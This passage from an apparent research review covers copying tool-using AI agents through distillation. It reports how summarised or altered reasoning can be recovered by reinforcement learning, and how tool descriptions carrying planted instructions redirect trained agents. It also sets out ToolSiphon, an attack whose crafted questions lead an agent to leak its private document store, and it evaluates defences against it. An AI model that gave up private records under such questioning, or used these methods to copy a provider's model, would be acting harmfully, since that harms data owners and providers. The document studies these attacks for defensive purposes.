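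ToolLLaMA completed 66.7% of the test tasks, ChatGPT 64.8% and GPT-4 71.1%. Vicuna, a LLaMA model trained on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, completed none, so it had not learned to use tools by imitating ChatGPT's text. ToolLLaMA matched ChatGPT partly because the test harness let all the models back out of dead ends. When they had to pursue a single line of attempts, ToolLLaMA fell to 29.0% and ChatGPT to 40.2%. ChatGPT judged which tasks counted as complete, and it agreed with human judges 87.1% of the time.

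Kang and colleagues showed that much smaller training sets could be enough when the tools were simpler. Their teacher, Qwen2.5-32B, answered 3,000 factual and mathematical questions using a Python interpreter and a search tool for a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. They recorded one run per question, discarded the runs with wrong answers, and trained student models on the rest. For comparison, they trained other students on reasoning that the teacher wrote without tools. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks, on which the teacher averaged 46.0% with its tools.

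| Student's parameters | With tools, before training | After training on written reasoning, no tools | After training on tool-use traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 1.8% | 13.6% | 19.2% |
| 1.5 billion | 7.9% | 21.2% | 28.0% |
| 3 billion | 21.2% | 27.7% | 33.6% |
| 7 billion | 36.5% | 33.5% | 39.9% |

The smallest students gained most because they could barely produce a working call beforehand. They still had trouble deciding what to do with results. Small students made fewer searches than large ones and often relied on the first document they found, even when it lacked the answer. Using tools also lowered performance where the student was already strong. On MATH500, a standard set of maths problems, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 62.2% after training on tool-use traces and 72.6% after training on written reasoning. Six of the eight benchmarks contained kinds of questions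 that were absent from the training data, but training and testing used the same two tools.

A good agent is not necessarily a good teacher. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) compared four teachers on tasks done by typing commands into a terminal, such as installing packages and repairing scripts. They trained two sizes of Qwen3 on 8,100 successful traces from each teacher, all on the same tasks. They then tested every agent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a separate set of terminal tasks.

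| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Average turns per trace | Qwen3-8B student | Qwen3-32B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 3.8 | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 5.4 | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 6.7 | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 7.3 | 10.5% | 20.6% |

Claude was the best agent but produced the worst students, which Yang and colleagues attribute to its tendency to act without looking first. DeepSeek examined a file or folder before changing it in 13.4% of its actions, compared with only 2.5% for Claude. Claude could presumably guess what it would find, but a weaker student that copied its short runs would guess wrong.

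Several further tests support this. When the team kept DeepSeek's inspection commands in the context but excluded them from the loss, the larger student's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%. The student needed training in issuing the commands as well as seeing their results. Longer traces did not help on their own. But when the researchers told Claude to inspect things before changing them, training on its new traces raised the larger student's score from about 15.5% to 19.5%. Claude's own success rate on the training tasks also rose, from 88.7% to 95.4%. A strong model's default behaviour may be hard to learn from, but that offers little protection against copying if an ordinary instruction can change the behaviour.

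The same experiments cast doubt on the rule of keeping only successful runs. With just 2,500 failed DeepSeek traces, the 32-billion-parameter student scored 16.1%, slightly more than it did with 8,100 successful traces from Claude. The smaller student scored only 3.5%, so using failures well may require a more capable student. The final training set contained 15,300 DeepSeek traces, including the failures, and raised Qwen3-32B's score from 3.4% to 24.3%, a large gain but still well short of DeepSeek's score. The terminal was the only tool in training and testing, though it gives access to many programs.

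Search agents have come closer to their teachers. In *Avoiding What Your Teacher Already Knows*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) used the open-weight model Kimi-K3 to train Qwen3.8-27B on 7,611 traces. The student's score rose from 44.1% to 66.4% on a 130-question subset of BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. Kimi-K3 scores 91.2% on the full benchmark.

Liu and colleagues found that a teacher's knowledge can make its traces less useful for training. When the teacher can already guess the answer, it only needs to confirm that guess, and a student without the same knowledge can learn little from the trace. They therefore asked the teacher whether it was familiar with each person, place or thing before building a question around it, and used only the unfamiliar ones. The student scored 63.6% on the test after training on 2,200 traces from the selected questions,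 and 55.1% after training on the same number from unselected questions. Adding another 5,411 traces to the better set raised the score by only 2.8 points, about as much as scores varied between repeated tests.

The method also worked with two other teachers and a different student, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, which scored about 2.5% before training. After training on 1,490 traces on selected questions, it reached 41.3% with GLM-5.1 as its teacher and 32.1% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. All the students had only search tools, so the results don't show whether they could use other tools.

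A student model can score highly without closely resembling its teacher. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B with its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The student had learned all of the teacher's types of action but relied more heavily on a few. Its successful runs shared 20.4% of the teacher's patterns of tool use, and its failed runs shared 19.3%. The researchers suggest that imitating the teacher's procedure more closely could help, but a difference of about one percentage point is weak evidence for this.

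### Tools the student has never seen

A commercial model can use a customer's newly invented tool from its schema alone. Copying this ability is harder than copying the use of a few fixed tools. Researchers test for it by keeping some tools out of the training data entirely. *Toolcompass* (2026) defines the problem this way and notes that an unseen tool may still do much the same job as a familiar one.

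ToolLLaMA did well on such tests. It completed 57.0% of single-tool tasks when the tool had appeared in training, 61.0% when the tool was new but belonged to a familiar category, and 62.0% when the whole category was new. ChatGPT's rates were 54.5%, 65.0% and 60.5%. The tests showed each model only the APIs relevant to its task, which made choosing a tool easier. However, ToolLLaMA's average hardly changed when a separate search program picked five candidates from the full collection instead.

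Qin and colleagues also tested ToolLLaMA on APIBench, a benchmark of machine-learning APIs from outside its training data, and found that it had more trouble finding the right tool than calling it. With the right documentation, ToolLLaMA wrote correct calls in 86% to 89% of cases, compared with 89% to 94% for Gorilla, a model of the same size that had trained on APIBench. When ToolLLaMA relied on the search program to find the documentation, it succeeded in only 17% to 51% of cases, similar to Gorilla with a standard search method.

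Students with narrower training have done much worse. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 6,050 examples of looking up places and doing calculations, then changed the tools. In one test, a tool kept its name but its description now included an instruction not to use it. The imitation-trained model's accuracy was 50.4 points lower than with unchanged tools, and the untrained model's was 29.8 points lower. In another test, a tool returned an instruction to use a different tool. The imitation-trained model lost 45.3 points and the untrained model lost 8.5. The trained model often continued as if the first call had worked. It had apparently learned to associate tool names with situations and to treat every call as successful, because its training examples contained nothing else.

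Lv and colleagues trained another copy of the model by reinforcement learning. It paid more attention to descriptions and changed course when a message told it to, but it also failed badly when the tools had to run in a new order, such as when a tool that used to come second had to come first. They repaired much of the damage from imitation by altering 30% of the training examples to include changed tool names, unexpected results and tasks that the agent should refuse. This reduced the losses in the two tests above to 4.1 and 5.3 points. A copier could make similar changes to traces it already has, perhaps with the help of an open model.

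These findings are compatible with ToolLLaMA's success. ToolLLaMA learned from thousands of APIs, so memorising names would not have been enough and it had to use the documentation. Lv and colleagues' model could do well in training without using the documentation much. Their tests were also harsher, since new tools do not normally have misleading names. The variety of tools in training is a plausible explanation for the difference, but no experiment has tested it by changing only the number of tools.

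Variety may not be enough. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) found that a model trained only on correct traces called tools resembling those in its training data more often than the tasks warranted. Letting the model try out tools before using them reduced this bias, and helped most with unfamiliar tools. *Toolcompass* offers a possible reason for the bias. After reinforcement learning on a set of simulated apps, a model's internal representations of tool calls were grouped mainly by app, with little sign that the model connected tools that do the same job in different apps.

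This matters less to a company that wants an agent only for its own six internal tools, because it can put all six in the training data. To sell a general tool-using model, a company needs the student to handle whatever tools its customers bring, and there is much less evidence that imitation can achieve this.

### What the copier has to supply

Besides the teacher's traces, a copier needs tasks, working tools, a way to check results and a student that can learn from the traces. Models can now provide much of this, apart from the student's ability to learn.

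Yang and colleagues started with about 36,000 questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, each with an accepted answer. Claude Opus 4.6 turned questions into terminal tasks by writing the instructions, files, a reference solution and tests. They then built each task in a container and kept it only if the reference solution passed. This check catches broken tasks but can miss tests that accept bad solutions.

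The tools may be stand-ins for the real ones. Kang and colleagues used an old copy of Wikipedia in place of a live search engine, and the benchmark BrowseComp-Plus uses a fixed collection of documents so that every agent gets the same results. A fixed collection costs less to search and makes experiments repeatable, but a student that practises only on one may be unprepared for dead links and contradictory pages. A terminal needs no stand-in, since the copier can run a real one, and work done in a terminal is also the easiest to check. Search agents usually need another model to judge their answers, as in the *SearchArt* and Kimi-K3 experiments, and any mistakes the judge makes carry over into the student's training.

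The student itself is harder to replace. *CAFE* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on BrowseComp-Plus, and it answered 4.4% of questions exactly right. Imitation raised this to 5.3%, reinforcement learning with GRPO to 6.8%, and *CAFE*'s own version of reinforcement learning to 7.7%. Yet a low starting score does not always mean that a model lacks the ability. The student that rose from about 2.5% to 41.3% with GLM-5.1's traces must already have had much of what searching requires, such as reading long documents and reasoning about them. A copier may not know which kind of student it has until it has paid for some traces and trained the student on them.

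## What the hidden reasoning between tool calls adds

A customer of a commercial API can usually record an agent's calls and their results, but gets little of the reasoning between them. That reasoning can show why the agent made each call, which explanations it ruled out, and how it decided that the work was finished. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, describes reasoning traces as a prime target for copiers. How much a copier loses without them depends on the task and on what the copier does after the first round of training.

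### A debugging run with and without its reasoning

Suppose a program that adds up a shop's sales fails a test. The test data contain one $100 order at noon each day, so the total for March should be $3,100, but the program reports $3,000. In this invented example, an agent fixes the program in five steps.

| Step | Result | Reasoning before the step |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | The March total is $100 too low | "See what fails." |
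| Open the report's code | It calls `orders_between` with 1 March and 31 March | "Exactly one day is missing. A time-zone error would move orders placed near midnight, and these are all at noon. Check the dates." |
| Open `orders_between` | It counts orders up to, but not including, the end date | "Does the function include its last day?" |
| Search for other uses of `orders_between` | The invoice code also uses it, and passes the first day of the next month | "I could make it include the last day, but other code may rely on the current rule." |
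| Pass 1 April in the report and run all the tests | Everything passes, with a warning about an old library | "Changing the function would add a day to every invoice. Change the report." |
| Finish | Final message to the user | "The invoice tests pass too. The warning has nothing to do with the totals." |

Without the last column, an experienced programmer could still guess why the agent searched for other uses of the function. But the time-zone theory and the change to `orders_between` never appear in the calls, because the agent considered and rejected both without acting on either. The calls also don't show why it ignored the warning. A student that saw only the calls might learn to search the code before every edit, or to move the end date whenever a monthly total is wrong.

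The training loss from the previous section shows the same difference. It covers both the reasoning at each step, rₜ, and the action, aₜ, and the two can be separated:

log p(rₜ, aₜ | hₜ) = log p(rₜ | hₜ) + log p(aₜ | hₜ, rₜ)

Once the student has written that other code may rely on the function, searching for that code is an obvious next action, so the last term is easy to learn. If the trace has no reasoning, the loss contains only log p(aₜ | hₜ), and the student has to learn to go from seeing the function to running the search without writing anything in between. It also learns to make calls immediately, because every example does so. This is a good reason to put some reasoning back into the traces. *Perceive, Interact, Reason* did this with GPT-5's traces.

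### Full reasoning and summaries on coding tasks

As part of the work behind *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic compared student models trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning with students trained on summaries of it. It tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects in which an agent edits the code and automatic tests check the result. Training on full reasoning led to a score of 80.4%, compared with 71.8% for summaries, according to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report on Anthropic's announcement.

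The gap equals 43 of the 500 problems, which is too many for chance in the test alone to explain. Opus 4.8 scores 88.6%, according to Faros AI's *What engineering leaders need to know about Claude Opus 4.8*. If the test conditions were similar, the student with summaries scored 16.8 points below its teacher, about twice as far below as the student with full reasoning.

It is harder to tell how much of the benefit of distillation survived summarising, because 许 doesn't name the student model or give its score before distillation. If the student started at 40%, full reasoning added 40.4 points and summaries added 31.8, or 79% as much. If it started at 70%, the gains were 10.4 and 1.8 points, so summaries provided only 17% of the benefit. The report also doesn't mention a student trained only on tool calls and results, which would be the closest match for a customer who leaves Claude Opus 5.5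 on its default setting and gets an empty reasoning field.

In February 2026, eight months before Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI argued in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that the benchmark no longer measured progress at the frontier, because some of its tests were faulty and its problems had leaked into models' training data. These faults probably distort the absolute scores more than the comparison between the two students, because if both started as the same model, any solutions that model had memorised would have helped both. But if Claude remembered published fixes from these projects, its full reasoning may have passed on details that the summaries left out, making the student trained on that reasoning seem better at debugging than it was.

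### What practice recovers in mathematics

A well-equipped copier would follow imitation with reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that most tests of defences leave out this second step. All the earlier evaluations that Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues found, including one in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, measured the student model immediately after distillation.

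They first trained open models on the same mathematics questions in different ways. Reinforcement learning produced more accurate students than imitation in all but one case. Imitation followed by reinforcement learning did best, although the team only had enough computing power to test this on students with up to 3 billion parameters.

The combination works because reinforcement learning, for which the team used GRPO, needs occasional successes to reward. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

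1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A student model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has a 0.8% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts, which would give reinforcement learning something to reward. For a student that solves it once in twenty tries, the chance is 34%. Both usually fail, but only the second can learn much by practising on the problem. Pass@k is the proportion of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. In Javaheri and colleagues' experiments, imitation raised pass@k for large k more than reinforcement learning did, but improved single-attempt accuracy less.

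A copier who plans to practise therefore needs traces that make the student succeed sometimes, and approximate reasoning may be enough. To test this, the team first used an open teacher, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, whose full reasoning they could read. Another model summarised each trace, keeping the steps and key results but not the full derivations. A small model that had not been trained with reinforcement learning then expanded each summary and final answer into a new chain of reasoning. The new reasoning had to be something a student could learn from, but it did not have to match the teacher's.

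The student was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Immediately after distillation, it did worse with the expanded summaries than with the originals. After reinforcement learning, the two versions performed essentially the same on two sets of harder problems, Minerva Math and MATH500, and both did better than a student trained with reinforcement learning but no distillation.

The team then repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, using the summaries that their APIs return. Claude's summaries were the shortest and GPT-5 mini's the longest. For comparison, the team obtained full reasoning from the Claude and GPT models through a security flaw that it reported to the companies. Google had already fixed the flaw in its models, so the team had no full reasoning from Gemini to compare. After reinforcement learning, students trained on expanded summaries again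 performed about as well as those trained on the full reasoning.

Reinforcement learning can also undo a defence that alters the reasoning instead of hiding it. Antidistillation sampling changes a teacher model's choice of words so that its traces are worse for training students. In tests at three strengths, it lowered the teacher's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86% in relative terms. At the two lower strengths, the damage to a half-billion-parameter student almost disappeared after reinforcement learning. The damage persisted at the highest strength, but a provider using that setting would be selling a very poor model.

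These results have several limitations. The main comparison leaves out GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, on which students sometimes lost more of their earlier ability after training on expanded summaries. The students were very small by 2026 standards. A 3-billion-parameter model may reach its limit during practice whichever traces it started with, and a larger student might have made better use of the full reasoning. Every experiment used mathematics, where a program can check an answer almost instantly and the student needs no outside tools.

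### What makes an output useful to a student

Allouah and colleagues also trained students on summaries from commercial models. Even when every example was weighted equally, without the selection described earlier, the students recovered what the researchers call "nontrivial capability". The researchers conclude that a provider should not assume summarising removes the risk.

They treat the conflict between provider and copier as a game about how useful each output is for training. Call this usefulness v. One way to estimate it is to check whether a small training step on the output would also improve the student's performance on the task that the copier cares about. The copier cannot create new outputs from the teacher, but can choose how much weight to give those it has. The provider can make useful outputs less likely, but can't change the model so much that it becomes unattractive to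 customers. Under these limits, the best responses are

copier's weight on an output ∝ e^(ηv)

provider's new probability ∝ old probability × e^(−λv)

where η and λ are larger when the copier or the provider has more freedom to make changes. With η = 2, for example, a trace with a usefulness of 1 gets about 7.4 times the weight of a trace with a usefulness of 0. Repetitive or garbled traces get little weight.

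The researchers used the provider's formula to design a defence called Product-of-Experts. It runs a small stand-in for the student alongside the teacher and steers the output away from text to which the teacher assigns a much higher probability than the stand-in does, which should be the text that teaches the student most. On GSM8K, its overhead was about 1.6 times the teacher's generation time, compared with 2.9 times for the strongest existing method. No defence was best on all three of leakage, overhead and trace quality.

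The experiments cover mathematical reasoning, but the definition of usefulness applies to any output. Allouah and colleagues list tool-use sequences and error corrections among the outputs a student can learn from. In the debugging run, the search for other uses of `orders_between` is a useful example even without the sentence that explains it.

### From short problems to long tasks

Hiding the reasoning may remove the best training material, which fits Anthropic's gap of 8.6 points. But Javaheri and colleagues' results suggest that it only delays a copier who can practise with a checker. They expect their method to work on long coding tasks too, because an agent reveals many intermediate outputs and summaries, but they did not test this.

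OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, argues for protecting exact reasoning traces. According to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security work. Those given the exact traces did better than those given high-level summaries, even after a small amount of reinforcement learning. This is the most relevant result for tool-using agents because it combines realistic tasks with reinforcement learning after imitation. However, O'Shei gives no scores, and more reinforcement learning might have closed the gap. OpenAI and Anthropic also have a commercial interest in showing that their hidden reasoning is worth protecting, and few outsiders have enough of it to repeat the experiments.

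Good reasoning traces might matter more for long tasks because small improvements at each step compound. Suppose a repair takes 50 steps, all of which must go right, and assume as before that mistakes are independent. A student that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the repair in 0.5% of attempts, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it in 7.7%. With eight attempts per task, the first has about a 4% chance of at least one success to learn from, and the second about 47%. A modest improvement from better traces could therefore decide whether practice works. A copier can reduce the problem by starting with easier repairs or giving partial credit for progress, but each attempt still means running an agent and its tools through a long task, which costs far more than marking a mathematics answer.

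The coding company Cognition offers some evidence of what practice can do on tasks like these. For Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-1.7*, the starting point was an open model, Kimi K2.7, that had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning. The new model scored 42.3% on FrontierCode 1.1, a coding benchmark, compared with 30.1% for Kimi K2.7 Code and 46.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a similar step from the larger Kimi K3:

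| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 44.2% | 50.0% | 50.9% | 53.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 92.8% | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 27.3% | 55.8% | 57.9% |

Practice closed most of the gap between Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode, but only about a sixth of the gap on Terminal-Bench 4, where even the best models fail many of the tasks. Cognition was not testing distillation, so the table can't show whether Claude's reasoning would have helped close the rest of the gap.

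It is also uncertain whether the Kimi models reached their starting level without such help. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses their developer, Moonshot, of trying to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces, though it does not establish that this material went into K2.7 or K3. It also accuses DeepSeek of having Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers. DeepSeek was already known for its reinforcement learning, so if Anthropic is right, a developer that could train models this way still thought an approximation of Claude's reasoning was worth paying for.

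All of this assumes the copier has a checker. In work that has none, such as advising on a contract, the copier depends more on the teacher's explanations. Withholding the reasoning probably protects the teacher more in such work, but neither the mathematics nor the coding experiments test this.

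## Copying the tool itself: calculators, search engines and private data

A student model can learn to write good tool calls from traces, but traces never contain the backend that runs those calls. A copier's options depend on the kind of backend.

| What the copier does | Typical backends | What the copy lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces it | Calculator, code interpreter, public search API | Little, though search engines differ |
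| Rebuilds it from its answers | Private document store, private scoring formula | Whatever the queries missed, and all later updates |
| Does without it | Live data feed, right to make payments, access to customers' accounts | The whole function, until someone grants the copier similar access |

A single product may need all three. An accounting agent might add up figures in Python, consult its developer's private notes on tax rulings, and pay invoices from a client's bank account. A rival could install Python in minutes and might recover many of the notes by asking the agent questions, but asking questions would not let it pay invoices from the client's account.

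### A calculator is easy to replace

There are 90 million eight-digit numbers, and so 8.1 × 10¹⁵ ordered pairs of them to multiply. At seven bytes each, the products would fill about 57 petabytes, roughly 3.5 million times the size of an 8-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter. A student therefore can't memorise all the answers, however many traces it trains on.

The model could learn a method instead, but long multiplication of two eight-digit numbers takes 64 single-digit products, plus carrying and adding. The University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes experiments in which small models with two to twelve layers solved fewer than 1% of four-digit multiplication problems after standard training. They had no good way to store intermediate results that they needed for later digits. In the same experiments, a two-layer model reached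 99% after one addition to the training. Models can learn to multiply, but traces of calculator calls won't teach them how because the traces leave out the calculator's intermediate steps.

The student can answer a multiplication question without knowing how to multiply. It has to recognise that the task calls for a calculator, copy sixteen digits and a multiplication sign into the call, and copy the result into its answer. Any calculator the copier connects will return the exact product.

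This helps small student models most. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested five small open models on 16,991 multiplication problems without letting them write out their working. The best model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, got 60.8% right, and Llama-3.2-3B got 25.0%. Accuracy fell steeply as the numbers grew. Gemma 4 E2B solved 40% of problems with two two-digit factors, but 2.6% with two three-digit factors and 0.8% when one factor had three digits and the other four. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by an average of only 1.1%, which might be close enough for an estimate but not for work that needs exact figures.

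Large models also make mistakes when they have to answer immediately. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, told GPT-5.2 to reply with only the number and tested every pair of factors in order of size. The model made no mistakes up to 126 × 126, then answered 10,314 instead of 10,414 for 127 × 82. The newest models do far better when they can work through the steps. In an informal test, the developer sanand0 (2025), in *LLM Mental Math*, set seven multiplications, five times each, with factors of up to nine digits. No model solved the largest one in May 2025, but by June 2026 GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right. The test was very small, and several problems used digits in sequence, such as 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, whose product may well appear in training data.

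A frontier model may therefore hardly need a calculator to multiply eight-digit numbers, whereas a small student almost certainly does. Large models can also fail on longer numbers. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested several on addition, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and reports that most already made a noticeable number of errors with 20-digit numbers. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, which usually wrote a short Python script to compute the sum.

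Sato points out that an agent with a calculator may still do a small sum itself and get it wrong, or mishandle a correct result. Those are faults in the policy, so a better calculator won't fix them. A code interpreter is almost as easy to replace as a calculator, as long as the copier installs the same libraries the teacher had.

### A search engine is for rent

When a model uses a search engine, the model writes the query and the engine finds and ranks the pages. Traces can teach another model the first task, writing queries. *Harness-Search* (2026) fine-tuned the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B on 1,132 responses from GPT-5.5's search runs. Recall, the share of the relevant material that the agent finds, rose by 1.2 to 13.2 points on all four test sets, although the training questions came from only one of them.

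Traces can't teach the student the search engine's index, because they contain only the few results returned for each query. They also can't keep the student up to date. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) tested models on 200 questions about news from the last two months of 2025. Nine models scored between 3.5% and 21.5% without a search engine, partly by guessing well, and between 27.0% and 84.5% with one.

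All the models used Tavily, a commercial search API that anyone can pay for, so the large differences between their scores came from the models and how they used the tool. Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, wrote its search or page requests in the wrong format in 44% of runs, compared with 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For a copier who rents a search engine, how the model uses it can matter more than the engine's index.

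The cost of using a substitute engine varies. Zhang and colleagues also tested two models with their own developers' search services:

| Model | Tavily | Developer's own search service |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 74.0% | 90.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.0% | 40.0% |

With the substitute, GPT-5.2 scored 16 points lower and Claude scored 42 points higher. Zhang and colleagues could only speculate about the causes, because the developers reveal little about these services. The services may also have made more or fewer searches than the five per question that the researchers allowed with Tavily, so the search engine may not explain the whole difference.

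In a more controlled comparison, Selvam and Ghosh (2026, *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*) gave the same GPT-5.4 agent 100 hard questions with each of three commercial search engines, using the same program to open pages every time. The agent answered 25 correctly with Brave, 25 with Tavily and 26 with Firecrawl. With so few questions, the true rates could differ by several percentage points.

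Which questions the agent answered correctly varied a lot by engine, which the totals don't show. It answered 44 questions correctly with at least one engine, but only 10 with all three. Selvam and Ghosh ran each engine once, so some of this may be ordinary variation between runs. Brave's search results alone contained enough evidence to answer 30 of the questions, compared with 16 for each of the other engines. The agent opened pages for 65% of questions with Brave and 81% with Firecrawl. If a copier trains a student on traces with long, informative search results, the student might stop reading too soon when its new engine returns short ones.

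Ranking makes a large difference even when the documents stay the same. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 830 difficult questions with different search programs, all searching the same fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with BM25, a long-established method that matches words, and 70.1% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural network that compares meanings. It also made slightly fewer searches with the neural network. Claude Opus 4 improved from 15.5% to 36.1%. A poor ranking method can therefore lower an agent's accuracy by 14 points or more, but the better method here is an open model that a copier can download.

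Many copiers train with a cheap substitute for a search engine and switch to a live one later. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *SAGE* that agents trained to search an old copy of Wikipedia could use Google without further training. In *Search-E1* (2026), a small model trained and tested only with Wikipedia answered 38.2% of questions correctly, and another trained and tested only with Google answered 38.9%. Wikipedia can answer most questions of the kind used in the test, so Google's larger index had little chance to help.

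Other results show a loss when the search engine changes. *CuSearch* (2026) trained models on search results that another model had made up. Its method beat standard reinforcement learning by 11.8 points when the results were simulated, but by only 5.1 points with a real search API, so some of what the model learned evidently suited only the simulator. *OpenResearcher* (2026) trained a model without any live searches and scored 54.8% on BrowseComp-Plus, up from 20.8% before training, but 26.3% on the original BrowseComp with live web search. The two benchmarks share most of their questions, but BrowseComp-Plus uses a fixed collection that is certain to contain the evidence, and the live web is far larger, so much of this drop probably comes from the harder search.

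### Rebuilding a private document store

A copier can't rent a private collection of medical consultations or research reports, but every answer based on it reveals a little of its contents. Zang and colleagues developed an attack, ToolSiphon, to collect enough of these answers to rebuild the records.

The attacker sees only the agent's final answers but knows roughly what the target tool does, perhaps from the product's advertising. In one of the test's two versions, the attacker also has general descriptions of the agent's other tools.

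Two obstacles limit which records a user's question can retrieve. The first, which Zang and colleagues call tool-selection uncertainty, is that the agent may use the wrong tool. A customer-support agent asked about refunds might consult its product FAQ when the attacker wants the refund policy, or mix material from both. The second is tool-argument compression, the loss of detail when the agent turns a question into a search term. Different questions can then produce the same search and return the same records.

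ToolSiphon deals with the first obstacle by comparing tools. It takes phrases from the target tool's description and favours those that closely match what the target does but don't match any similar tool, so its questions focus on what sets the target apart. If the attacker has no descriptions of the other tools, a language model makes up plausible ones for the comparison.

To address the second obstacle, ToolSiphon includes details from earlier answers, such as a disease name or an identifier, in its next questions. An agent that shortens a question is more likely to keep a name than a long description. Each new answer supplies more names, so the attacker gradually reaches records that the earlier questions missed. When the answers stop providing new details, ToolSiphon moves to another part of the collection.

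Zang and colleagues tested three kinds of tool with two datasets each. Tools that retrieve documents by meaning held medical consultations and financial news. Database tools held marketing emails and Pokémon data, and keyword search tools held Chinese statutes and documents from research on gender bias. Each dataset had 200 records. The agent ran on Gemini 3 Flash and had ten tools, two of which were similar to the target. Each attack was limited to 200 questions.

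| Attack | Records recovered, other tools described | Records recovered, no descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest baseline, Jail-IKEA | 47.0% | 42.2% |
| ToolSiphon | 74.3% | 66.3% |

A record counted as recovered only if a language model judged that the attacker had the right record with its main information intact. Human experts checked 400 of these judgements and found few mistakes. The recovered wording was also close to the original, with a text-overlap score of 83.2% when the attacker had descriptions of the other tools and 76.7% without them.

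Of the six baselines, one asked ordinary questions and another demanded everything in the tool. RAG-Thief and IKEA were designed for systems that search a document collection directly, and MEXTRA for extracting an agent's memory. The sixth, Jail-IKEA, was a version of IKEA given the same information about the tools as ToolSiphon. It found few new records after about 50 to 70 questions, while ToolSiphon kept finding them.

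Further tests on three of the datasets measured the effect of the attack's two methods. With neither method, the attack recovered an average of 16.7% of records. Comparing tools to get the agent to use the right one raised this only to 29.0%, but the recovered text was fairly accurate. Reusing details did more to reach new records, raising the average to 56.7%, though much of the extracted text was irrelevant or came from the wrong tools. Using both methods raised it to 68.7%.

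Heavy legitimate use also reveals much of the private data. Asking 200 expert-level medical exam questions recovered 41% of the consultation records, and asking 1,000 recovered 53%, although the recovered wording matched the originals poorly. ToolSiphon recovered 82% of the same records with 200 questions.

The collections were tiny, with one question available for every record. When Zang and colleagues enlarged them but kept the limit of 200 questions, the share recovered held steady up to 500 records and fell at 700 and 1,000. At 500 records, each question recovered nearly two new records on average. Even at two per question, copying three quarters of a 100,000-record store would take 37,500 questions. ToolSiphon is therefore a serious threat to a small, carefully written handbook, but it would take much longer to copy a large archive.

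A partial copy is also less useful than the percentage suggests when an answer depends on several records. If a copy has 74.3% of the records and the missing ones are random, it has everything needed for 74% of questions that depend on one record, but only 41% of questions that depend on three.

### How well defences protected the records

Zang and colleagues tested defences at several points between the question and the answer. A filter that blocked suspicious words reduced recovery of the medical records only from 82% to 77%, and of the emails from 59% to 58%. A language model that judged the intention behind each question did better but didn't stop the attack. Both defences fell short because they check one question at a time, and the attack becomes apparent only over a series of questions.

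Another filter checked the agent's answers for passages copied from the private text. This also reduced the leak, but an answer can still reveal a fact in different words. Adding random noise to retrieval helped too, but this works only for tools that retrieve documents by meaning, and it may make ordinary answers worse.

The most effective defence that works with any kind of tool was an instruction telling the agent to refuse extraction attempts. The table compares this defence with a separate experiment in which the agent had other tools that did the same job as the target but held different records. The attacker had descriptions of these other tools throughout.

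| Agent's set-up | Medical records | Marketing emails | Statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82% | 59% | 74% |
| Told to refuse extraction | 58% | 42% | 63% |
| One other tool does the same job | 47% | 36% | 42% |
| Two other tools do the same job | 25% | 19% | 24% |

When several tools do the same job, the attacker can't tell which one supplied a record. This protects a provider that needs to keep one particular source secret. It protects much less against a rival who wants to build a similar service. Zang and colleagues acknowledge that such a rival can keep every useful record, whichever tool it came from.

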